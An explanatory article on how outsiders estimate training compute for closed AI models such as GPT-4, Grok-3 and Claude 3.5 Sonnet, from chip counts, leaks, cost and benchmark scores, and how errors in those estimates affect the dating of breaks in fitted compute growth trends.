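# How estimated training compute for closed AI models affects the dating of trend breaks

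## Training compute, undisclosed models and fitted trend breaks

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. For the largest models, it has grown several-fold every year for more than a decade. Researchers use this growth rate to describe how fast the field is scaling up and to project the next few years. They estimate it by plotting each model's compute against its release date and fitting a line through the points. Where the trend seems to bend or jump, they date a trend break, a time when growth sped up or slowed down, or when compute shifted to a new level.

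Many of the points on such a plot are outsiders' estimates. The best-known case is GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's training compute, hardware or size, and OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. The report does include graphs with compute on the horizontal axis, but the axis is scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1. Such a graph can show that a small test model used a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but not how much either model used. Published trends put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure that the research institute Epoch AI inferred from secondhand reports. Any error in that estimate affects a trend line fitted to it, by an amount that depends on the fitting method.

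### What the figures count

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication in the format computers use for numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations a chip carries out each second. Under the estimation guide that Epoch AI publishes with its data, a combined multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, and a low-precision operation counts the same as a high-precision one, although chips do low-precision arithmetic faster. For some older models, the figure is a count of integer operations instead.

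A model's training compute is the total compute used in its final training run, plus the compute used to train any earlier model the developer built it on. It excludes preparatory experiments.

A closed model is one whose developer does not release the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Developers of closed models sometimes publish enough information to calculate the training compute. OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, but in 2020 it published the model's size and the amount of training text, which give a compute of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Since GPT-4, developers of closed models have usually not disclosed their training compute.

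Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by estimated training compute when it came out, but other definitions are in use. Epoch AI's own field guide reserves the "frontier" label for the top five. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) identified "large-scale" models by how far their training compute exceeded that of other models from about the same date. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, included every model with at least a tenth of the previous record holder's compute.

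The estimated growth rate depends a good deal on the choice of rule. Epoch AI applied two rules to the same data, from 2010 to May 2024. The older rule, a threshold relative to contemporary models, gave growth of 3.7x a year, while the top-ten rule gave 5.3x. The exact cut-off matters much less, since every choice from the top five to the top twenty gives a rate between 5.15x and 5.44x. Membership also depends on the compute estimates themselves. If an outsider's guess for a closed model is far too low, the model may fall out of the top ten, and the fit then omits it rather than including it at the wrong value.

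### Fitting a growth trend

On an ordinary scale the latest few models would squash everything before them flat against the bottom of the graph. Analysts therefore take the base-10 logarithm of each model's compute. One unit on this scale is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten, and growth by a constant factor each year becomes a straight line:

log₁₀ C = a + b·t

Here C is training compute in FLOP, t is the release date in years, a is the level at t = 0, and b is the slope. Ordinary least squares finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Because the distances are logarithmic, they depend on the ratio between a model's compute and the trend, so a model at twice the trend lies as far from the line as a model at half of it.

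With a slope of b orders of magnitude a year, compute multiplies each year by a growth factor of 10^b. The doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀ 2 / b, or about 3.61/b. For example, a slope of 0.7 gives a growth factor of about 5.0 and a doubling time of about 5.2 months.

Small differences in growth rate compound over a few years. To check its growth rates, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 in May 2020 and projected the size of the largest model at GPT-4's release date, not quite three years later. Growth of 4x a year gives about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growth of 5x gives about 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4 falls between the two, which Epoch took as support for a trend of 4–5x a year. That is reasonable, but an error of a factor of two in the GPT-4 estimate would be enough to make one or the other rate look exactly right.

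### Kinks and discontinuities

A single straight line assumes that the growth rate never changed. Analysts relax the assumption in two ways. At a kink, the slope changes but the line stays in one piece:

log₁₀ C = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ)

The break date is τ (tau). The last term is zero before τ, so the slope is b until then and b + d afterwards. If growth drops from 7x a year to 4x, for example, b is 0.85 and d is −0.24.

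At a discontinuity the line jumps to a new level, and its slope may change too:

log₁₀ C = a + b·t, for t < τ

log₁₀ C = a + b·t + j + d·(t − τ), for t ≥ τ

A jump of j = 1 means that models released just after τ used ten times the compute that the old trend implied. If j is zero, the equation reduces to a kink. (In its tables Epoch labels the kink "discrete acceleration", even where growth slowed down.)

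Whether an analyst fits a kink or a discontinuity can affect conclusions about recent growth as well as about the past. A cluster of very large models might reflect a one-off jump followed by moderate growth, or steeper growth with no jump, and the data points alone often fit both explanations fairly well. In Epoch's 2024 fit to all frontier models, growth after the break was 3.33x a year with a kink and 4.35x a year with a discontinuity.

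### Choosing the break date

A line with a break in it always fits at least as well as a line without one, since it has more numbers to adjust. A fair comparison therefore has to charge for the extra flexibility. The usual way to do this is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For a least-squares fit, and leaving out a constant, it is

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

where n is the number of models, k is the number of fitted parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances from the line. The first term falls as the fit improves. The second rises with every added parameter. Lower scores are better.

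With 100 models, each extra parameter raises the BIC by ln(100), or 4.6 points. A kink adds two parameters, the change of slope and the date, so it must cut the sum of squares by about 9% to offset that increase. As a rule of thumb, Lohn treats a BIC difference between two fits of less than 2 as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence, and 5 to 10 as strong evidence.

To find the date, the analyst fits the best line with a break at each candidate date, records its BIC, and keeps the date with the lowest score. The analyst accepts the break only if that score is also lower than the score for an unbroken line. Epoch AI's 2024 study excluded any date that would leave fewer than ten models on one side, because a slope fitted to only a few points is unreliable. This rule is sensible, but it means a slowdown cannot appear in the fit until at least ten qualifying models have followed it.

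Epoch also checked its fits by cross-validation. It fitted the line to nine tenths of the models, measured the error on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every model had been held out once. The two tests disagreed on Google DeepMind's largest models, where the BIC favoured a discontinuity and cross-validation did not. Epoch kept the plain exponential.

Choosing the fit with the lowest BIC gives a single date for a break but doesn't show how uncertain that date is. Analysts estimate the uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the list of models, with replacement, so that some models appear more than once and others not at all, and then repeat the whole search on that sample. Epoch did this 1,000 times for each fit. The middle 90% of the resulting dates form a 90% interval, and the share of samples in which the broken line beats the plain exponential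 roughly indicates how secure the break is. A break can be well supported even when its date is uncertain. Among the ten largest language models, the broken line beat the plain exponential in 98% of samples, but the interval around the break date, June 2020, ran from April 2019 to December 2021.

All of this resampling keeps each model's compute value fixed at the database's estimate. Independent errors in those estimates add scatter around the fitted line, which widens the interval. But an error that shifts the estimates for all the recent closed models in the same direction looks like a real change in growth, and resampling cannot detect it.

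### The breaks in question and the data behind them

Analysts have proposed breaks at five points in the compute series. Sevilla and colleagues described an acceleration around 2010–2012, as deep learning took hold, and OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* also separated two eras at 2012. Sevilla and colleagues described a separate, higher trend of very large models that began in 2015–2016. Epoch AI and Lohn both fitted a slowdown at the frontier around 2018, which Lyzhov (2021) had argued for earlier. Epoch dates another slowdown, among the largest language models, to about 2020. The fifth proposed break is a possible slowdown after GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because of the time it takes to obtain chips and build data centres, but this is a forecast, not a fitted break.

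Most published trend fits, including most of those just listed, use a database maintained by Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2021. It began as the 123 systems that Sevilla and colleagues compiled for their 2022 paper, including some data from three other tracking projects. By May 2024 it held 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010. Notable models are roughly those that were highly cited, widely used, historically important or the best of their time on some benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the database covered more than 3,700 models of all kinds by 24 November 2026. Epoch AI's field guide lists compute figures for 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38%.

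According to *AI Models*, the public page for Epoch AI's database, staff take training compute from publications where they can and otherwise estimate it from a model's architecture and data or from its hardware and running time. Some estimates rest on leaks, partial hardware information or benchmark scores. An automated search looks for new models every week, and Epoch updates the downloadable file daily. Two analysts who run the same fit a few months apart may well be using different data.

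Agreement between analyses is also weaker evidence when they rely on the same source. Lohn, for example, worked outside Epoch and used a different definition of the frontier, but he fitted his kinked line to a November 2023 copy of Epoch's data. If an important estimate in that copy was wrong, his result and Epoch's could agree partly because both contain the same mistake.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This trend follows the top five models. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year, or a doubling time of 6 to 4.6 months. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For notable models of every kind, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave a lower rate in September 2025, 4.4x a year since 2010.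 The two rates cover different sets of models over different periods, so the gap between them does not by itself show that growth has accelerated.

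## Estimating compute from chips, running time, leaks and cost

Outsiders have to estimate a closed model's training compute from other facts that have become public. The best starting points are the hardware and how long it ran, or the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on. Where neither pair is known, analysts sometimes work backwards from the cost of the training run.

### Chips and running time

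The hardware formula is

C = N × P × u × T

where N is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, u is utilisation (the share of that peak speed that the run achieves) and T is the running time in seconds.

ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020, is a case where the developer disclosed about half of what the formula needs. OpenAI reported that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work that one Nvidia V100 chip would do in 2,500 days. It did not report the number format or the utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, fills the gaps by assuming 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 peaks at 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

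2,500 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The formula multiplies its inputs, so a percentage error in any one of them produces the same percentage error in the compute estimate. But some inputs are harder to estimate than others.

The number of chips is often the least certain input. Developers announce the size of a whole cluster more readily than the share that a particular run used, so the cluster's size is only an upper limit on the number of chips in the run. Even with satellite images of the site that OpenAI probably used for GPT-4.5, Epoch AI could only place the number of chips between 40,000 and 100,000, a 2.5-fold range.

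If the developer does not name the chip, Epoch guesses it from the company and the year. For instance, it would assume that Google used its own current-generation TPU chips. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives a 16-bit peak of 99 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, or 990 × 10¹² per chip. The A100, the generation before, peaks at 312 × 10¹², so guessing the wrong one of the two changes the compute estimate about threefold.

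Once the analyst knows the chip, the manufacturer's documentation gives its peak speed, which depends on the number format. An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit. Tom's Hardware puts the chip's speed at around 1,000 × 10¹² FLOP/s for 16-bit training, while ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* puts it at about 2,000 × 10¹² without specifying a format. Using the higher figure for a 16-bit run would double the compute estimate. The uncertainty is larger for some older models. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100, but didn't report the precision or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. Epoch estimates that these missing details could change the compute by a factor of four.

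Utilisation falls short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory or from each other, and because hardware fails. Large runs typically achieve 30–50%. An estimate that assumes 40% will therefore be a third too high if the true figure is 30%, and a fifth too low if it is 50%. This error is modest by the standards of the field, but it can be larger when a run goes badly and the developer has to keep restarting it.

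Running time is hard to estimate because developers seldom announce when a training run starts. OpenAI disclosed that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but not when it began, and in early online discussions outsiders guessed that the run had lasted anywhere from about three months to more than six. Release dates help little because testing and fine-tuning can take months, and GPT-4 came out seven months after its training finished.

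### Model size and training text

The other direct method counts the arithmetic itself. For a language model built on the transformer, the standard design since about 2018, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × A × D

where A is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes during training.

The 6 comes from the two stages of training. In the forward pass, the model reads the text and predicts each next token. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change each parameter to reduce the prediction error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP, because at each layer the computer has to calculate how the error depends on both the layer's parameters and its inputs. It needs the result for the inputs to do the same calculation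 for the layer before.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The formula counts only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token, because the rest add no computation for that token.

Epoch prefers counting to the hardware formula when it has enough information for both, since counting requires no guess about utilisation. The short counting formula is still an approximation. Epoch's guide works through the original 2017 transformer layer by layer and arrives at 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That model had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the short formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is 37% too high. Most of the gap comes from the embeddings, a lookup table that held nearly a third of the model's parameters but needs almost no arithmetic. The table is a tiny fraction of a model with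 hundreds of billions of parameters, so this error mostly disappears. An opposite error comes from leaving out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the passages the model reads.

For closed models, these approximations matter much less than the quality of the two inputs. Reports of a model's size often give total parameters rather than active ones. Reports of the training text may count each document once even though the model was trained on it several times, but the formula needs the number of tokens processed, including repeats. A developer that trained on its text twice used twice the compute that a count of unique tokens would suggest.

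### GPT-4

Almost everything outsiders believe about GPT-4's training compute goes back to one article, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip industry, published it on 10 July 2023, four months after the model's release. Patel and Wong gathered their information "from many sources", which they did not name, and put the details behind a paywall. Copies were on Twitter and Pastebin by the next day, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

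The leaked account has OpenAI training GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at a utilisation of about 32% to 36%. Patel and Wong blamed the low utilisation partly on the number of hardware failures, each of which forced OpenAI to restart from a saved copy. At 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip, the low ends of both ranges give

25,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.32 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and the high ends give

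25,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.36 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Patel and Wong's own total is 2.15 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI lists 2.1 × 10²⁵ in its table of the largest models and describes the figure as an estimate from training hardware and duration.

The leak also contains what the counting formula needs. It describes a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, divided mainly among 16 experts of about 111 billion each. Each token passes through two experts and through some parameters that all tokens share, about 280 billion in all. With 13 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

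6 × 280 × 10⁹ × 13 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two calculations agree, but both rely on the same leak, so both could be wrong if Patel and Wong's sources were wrong about the run.

The two calculations may also not be independent, even within the leak. Suppose that Patel and Wong, or their sources, got the total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ by counting, and then divided it by what 25,000 A100s could do at peak speed. This gives a utilisation of 31.9% over 100 days and 35.4% over 90 days, which is almost exactly the leaked range. If the range came from this division, nobody measured the utilisation, and the hardware calculation just reproduces the total it started from. The spread from 1.9 to 2.4 × 10²⁵ would also be an artefact, because the lower utilisation belongs with the longer run and every consistent pairing gives about 2.15 × 10²⁵.

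A later SemiAnalysis article fits this reading. In June 2024, Patel and Nishball repeated the total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ and the 90 to 100 days, but put the cluster at about 20,000 A100s. With a fifth fewer chips, reaching the same total would require a utilisation of 40–44%. One would expect the total to stay the same despite the lower chip count if it had come from a source other than the hardware formula.

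Other estimates use similar hardware but reach a higher figure. *A Really Big Computer* (geohot, 2023), a blog post from the month after the leak, gives 25,000 A100s, about 90 days and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 49%. At least one online estimate had already reached about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the leak, using a chip count from an investment bank's note, a duration inferred from OpenAI's timeline and an assumed utilisation of 50%. Utilisation alone can therefore account for the whole difference between 2 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it is the input outsiders have the least evidence for in this case.

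| Estimate of GPT-4 | A100 chips | Days | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Wong, low ends | 25,000 | 90 | 32% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Patel and Wong, high ends | 25,000 | 100 | 36% | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Patel and Nishball | 20,000 | 90–100 | 40–44% (implied) | 2.15 × 10²⁵ |
| geohot | 25,000 | 90 | 49% (implied) | 3 × 10²⁵ |

A range that better reflects the uncertainty would use the leaked chip count and number of days but not the leaked utilisation. At the usual utilisation of 30–50%, 95 days of training gives a total of 1.9–3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 25,000 chips, or 1.5–2.6 × 10²⁵ with 20,000. The published 2.1 × 10²⁵ is a sensible central value, but it could be about a third too low or 40% too high even if the leaked hardware details are all true. In Epoch's check of its growth rates, a value in the upper part of this range would favour growth of 5x a year over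 4x.

Training compute depends on the number of parameters active for each token, which the leaked total doesn't determine. In June 2023, before Patel and Wong's article, the programmer George Hotz said that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. The Decoder reported that Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch, thought he might have heard the same. Hotz's figures give 1.76 trillion parameters, which agrees with the leaked total of 1.8 trillion. But if each token passed through two experts of that size, the active count would be 440 billion and the training compute 3.4 × 10²⁵. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters in the formula would give 1.4 × 10²⁶, more than six times Epoch's figure.

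According to the leak, OpenAI used about another 2 trillion tokens to fine-tune the model after adding a component for reading images. If those tokens passed through the same active parameters, they would add about 15% to the compute estimate. Epoch records fine-tuning separately, so its figure need not include them.

### Looking for independent confirmation of GPT-4

The most promising outside source is Nvidia, which sold OpenAI the chips. According to Chiang's transcript of the March 2024 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's latest state-of-the-art model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. He put the training computation at 30 to 50 "billion quadrillion" operations, or 3–5 × 10²⁵. ZDNET's report of the speech gives only the lower end of that range.

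Huang's range starts above Epoch's published estimate, which is weak evidence that the estimate is too low. He may well have known the true figure, but he did not name GPT-4, and he could have been repeating the leak, since his figure of 1.8 trillion parameters had been public for eight months by then. His arithmetic was also loose. He described the total as parameters multiplied by tokens, with no factor of 6 and no allowance for inactive experts, and used it to explain why customers need bigger chips.

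Inflection AI, a competitor of OpenAI, reported using 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Inflection-2 and later said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 would therefore put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴, less than the older and weaker Inflection-2. Epoch thought this unlikely and entered 1.0 × 10²⁵ for Inflection-2.5 instead. It could equally well have kept the 40% and raised its estimate for GPT-4 to at least 2.5 × 10²⁵. But Inflection had no obvious way of knowing how much compute OpenAI had used, and its 40% may be based on the same rumours. A newer model can also outperform an older one with less compute.

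Patel and Wong wrote that OpenAI had wanted to scale up 100-fold from GPT-3. Taken literally, this implies about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the 100-fold increase was an aim, and their article needs checking.

All three hints point somewhat above 2.1 × 10²⁵, and none is clearly independent of the leak. Neither OpenAI nor any clearly independent public source has confirmed the estimate. It has nonetheless become a standard reference point. Lee (2025), in the Epoch publication *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, used it as a unit of capacity for new data centres and still gave the training time as 90 to 100 days.

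### Working backwards from money

Developers sometimes say roughly what a model cost when they will not say how they trained it. Dividing the cost by the price of an hour on one chip gives the number of chip-hours, and the hardware formula does the rest:

C = (cost / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × P × u

An H100 running at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. At $2 an hour, a million dollars buys about 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

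A vague cost figure does little to narrow an estimate of training compute. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". Each row of the table below is a reasonable reading of that remark, assuming Anthropic used H100s or chips with a similar price and speed.

| Cost | Price per H100-hour | Utilisation | Number format | Training compute (FLOP) |
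|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $4 | 30% | 16-bit | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| $40 million | $2 | 40% | 16-bit | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
| $80 million | $2 | 35% | 8-bit | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

The estimates span almost a factor of ten. The price, the meaning of "a few" and the number format each contribute a factor of two, and utilisation contributes much less. The 35% in the last row is the highest 8-bit utilisation that Patel and Nishball reported for very large runs on H100s. The top of the range therefore requires both a well-run cluster and a generous reading of the budget.

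The hourly price is especially uncertain because large customers negotiate private rates. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run, Epoch used a range of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. Estimates for the older A100 also varied, even within one firm. In January 2023, SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* priced a hypothetical run of about three months on 100,000 A100s at about $300 million, or roughly $1.40 per A100-hour. Six months later, Patel and Wong used $1 per A100-hour to estimate GPT-4's cost at $63 million.

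An even larger problem is what the developer means by cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues compared several definitions in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). They preferred amortised cost, the value that the hardware loses during the run plus the cost of energy. They assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones come out. The simpler measure, chip-hours multiplied by the rental price on a public cloud, gives costs about twice as high on average.

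The two cost measures need different prices, and mixing them distorts the compute estimate. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's amortised cost at $40 million. Dividing that by Patel and Wong's rental price of $1 per chip-hour, at 34% utilisation, gives only 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the leaked cost of $63 million gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ at the same price. Cottier and colleagues estimate that buying the hardware outright would have cost $800 million. Mistaking that sum for the cost of the run would imply that GPT-4 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

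A developer's cost figure might also cover more than the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the total compute used to develop a model, including experiments and failed attempts, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. For the four models they studied in detail, staff accounted for 29–49% of the total development cost and computing hardware for 47–64%. If an executive quoted the cost of the whole project, the final run might account for about an eighth to a half of it. Amodei's phrase "to train" suggests that he meant only the final run. He also said that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rules out one possible source of extra compute.

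Epoch used benchmark scores to estimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate is well within the range implied by the training cost, but that range is wide enough to include most plausible figures.

Epoch estimated the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, directly from its cost. Anthropic's comments suggested "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ and a central estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵. The central estimate is close to the geometric mean of the range, so on a logarithmic trend plot it sits near the middle, with about half an order of magnitude of uncertainty on each side. The plotted point alone does not show that the estimate is based on a remark about cost.

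Epoch's figure for Mistral Large, a French model from February 2024, also comes from cost, but with more specific inputs. Epoch combined a training cost for the model with the rates of Scaleway, a French company that rents out chips, and got 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This removes much of the guesswork about price, provided that Mistral paid something close to Scaleway's rates. If it paid less per chip-hour, the same money bought more chip-hours and the true compute is higher. If it paid just 10% more, the estimate drops to 10²⁵ FLOP, the cut-off for Epoch's list of the largest models. For the successor, Mistral Large 2, Epoch also used information about the training cluster and benchmark scores, and arrived at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

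### Grok-3 and Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI has been unusually open about its hardware, so Epoch rates its compute estimate for the company's closed model Grok-3 as more precise than its estimate for GPT-4. Epoch estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, more than 20 times the GPT-4 figure. It based this on the training time, the available hardware, and material and statements from xAI and Musk.

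A rough reconstruction supports a figure of about that size. xAI had its first 100,000 H100s in Memphis running by early September 2024 and finished the main part of the training by early January 2025. Around 120 days on those chips, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, comes to 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Before the cluster existed, Patel and Nishball had calculated that 100 days on 100,000 H100s would yield about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. Their figures imply 3.4 × 10²⁶ for the same 100 days in 16-bit.

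The easiest mistake would be to use the wrong number of chips. By the time Grok-3 came out, xAI was advertising a cluster of 200,000 chips, but the second 100,000 took another 92 days to install and could have contributed only towards the end of training. Assuming 200,000 chips throughout would nearly double the estimate.

Comparing Grok-3 with Grok-2 gives a partial check. Epoch estimates that Grok-2 took 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Musk said that Grok-3 used 15 times as much compute, or 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while a member of xAI's team said 10 times, or 3.0 × 10²⁶. Musk may have been comparing the number of chips, since he also said that xAI trained Grok-2 on fewer than 8,000 chips, and 15 times that is roughly the size of the new cluster. If so, the lower ratio is the better guide to compute.

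These calculations put Grok-3 between about 3 and 6 × 10²⁶. As a ratio, that range is no narrower than the GPT-4 range that assumes the leaked chip count and running time are correct, but the inputs for Grok-3 are more trustworthy. xAI announced the type and number of chips and the approximate dates, so only utilisation, number format and the exact length of the run have to be estimated. GPT-4's chip count and running time are secondhand, and could be wrong by more than the range allows. Epoch rates Grok-3 "high-precision" and GPT-4 "low-precision", which seems right, although no outsider has audited xAI's statements and the company has an incentive to exaggerate its scale.

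Training compute for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is harder to estimate. Epoch's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is less than 10% above its figure for Grok-3, and the uncertainty in either figure is far larger than that difference. xAI's reported hardware could have supplied much more compute. Tom's Hardware reported that month that xAI was running about 230,000 chips to train Grok, including 30,000 of a newer type. The other 200,000, counted as H100-class chips at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, would need 73 days to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and about 146 days to reach 10²⁷.

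The size of the cluster alone therefore cannot rule out a much larger run. The total depends on how long xAI devoted the whole cluster to this model, and outsiders know less about that than about the number of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* noted that some people believed xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but called the claim dubious and said that other estimates were closer to 10²⁶. Epoch's estimate is half the higher figure and five times the lower.

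## Estimating compute from benchmark scores

Outsiders can still test a closed model when they have no chip count, training time, model size or usable cost figure for it. Models with more training compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so an analyst can use a closed model's scores to estimate how much compute a better-documented model would have needed to match them. Epoch AI used this method, called benchmark imputation, to estimate training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

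Epoch's mid-2025 list of the largest models gives numerical compute estimates for 25 models. Seven of those estimates depend entirely on benchmark scores, and two more depend on them partly. All nine models came out between November 2023 and February 2025, when a break after GPT-4 would show up.

### From a score to a compute figure

Epoch AI starts by collecting scores on tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It needs scores for both the closed models and a reference set of models whose compute it can calculate directly, such as Meta's Llama 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4.

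For each benchmark, it then fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, of score against the logarithm of compute. A small model does little better than guessing, a very large one gets nearly everything right, and the score climbs most steeply in between. In its simplest form the curve is

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where S is the score as a fraction, x is log₁₀ of training compute, m is the value of x at which a model gets half the questions right, and k sets the steepness. Solving for x gives the compute that goes with a closed model's score:

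x = m + ln(S / (1 − S)) / k

Suppose that m = 25 and k = 1. A score of 60% then gives an estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a score of 63% gives 3.4 × 10²⁵, about a third more. The curve flattens at higher scores, so going from 90% to 93% multiplies the estimate by about 2.5. A benchmark that the best models have nearly mastered is therefore of little use for estimating their compute.

The bottom and top of the curve also need adjusting. Guessing alone earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and errors in the test can make a score of 100% impossible. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that Epoch rescales scores to allow for both when it combines benchmarks into a single fit of model capability. The original version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 40–43% of its questions. A model that solved every valid problem would have scored only about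 60%, which would look middling on an uncorrected curve.

Finally, Epoch takes the median of the compute estimates from all the available benchmarks, because an estimate from a single benchmark can be far off. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Each point therefore corresponds to about 21% more compute. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) reports GPQA scores of 71.4% for GPT-4.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4o. At Denain's rate, the gap of almost 18 points corresponds to 30 times as much compute, which would put GPT-4.5 above 10²⁷ FLOP if the figure for GPT-4o is right. Epoch's medians for the two models differ by a factor of only 1.7.

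The median doesn't help if most of the benchmarks err in the same direction. Developers concentrate on different skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general ability would predict, and worse on one that used images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. A compute estimate based mainly on coding tests would therefore probably be too high for a Claude model.

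### Choosing the reference models

The curve converts scores into compute correctly only if the closed model scores as high for a given amount of compute as the reference models do. Within a model family, where a developer trains several sizes with the same recipe, scores follow compute quite closely. The relationship is looser between families, and it changes over time as developers find better data, architectures and training methods. Denain found that recent models outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of compute.

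An old reference set would make a newer closed model seem to have used more training compute than it did. To limit this error, Epoch AI fitted a curve to only the Llama 3 models and kept reference models that scored at or above the curve for their compute. Llama 3 was a convenient baseline because Meta released it in 2024 in several sizes and published the training details. But the filter removes only inefficient models. Epoch expected closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be more efficient than Llama 3. If they were also more efficient than the other models that passed the filter, their compute estimates are still too high.

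Epoch left out reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them to do so in a separate stage after the main training run (pre-training). Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that a model given this extra stage can reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, although the reduction varies by benchmark and the estimate rests on limited data.

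In its strongest setting, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 79.7% on GPQA, ahead of GPT-4.5, and 87.3% on a mathematics competition where GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%. Using a curve fitted to ordinary models, we would estimate from either test that o3-mini had used more training compute than GPT-4.5. But Epoch thinks o3-mini probably used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, because it is so small.

Scores for recent models also depend on how much compute the tester allows when the model answers. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks and found that low scores may reflect a small compute budget rather than a weak model. Newer models gained the most at large budgets. One model can therefore have several scores on the same benchmark, each of which would give a different estimate of its training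 compute.

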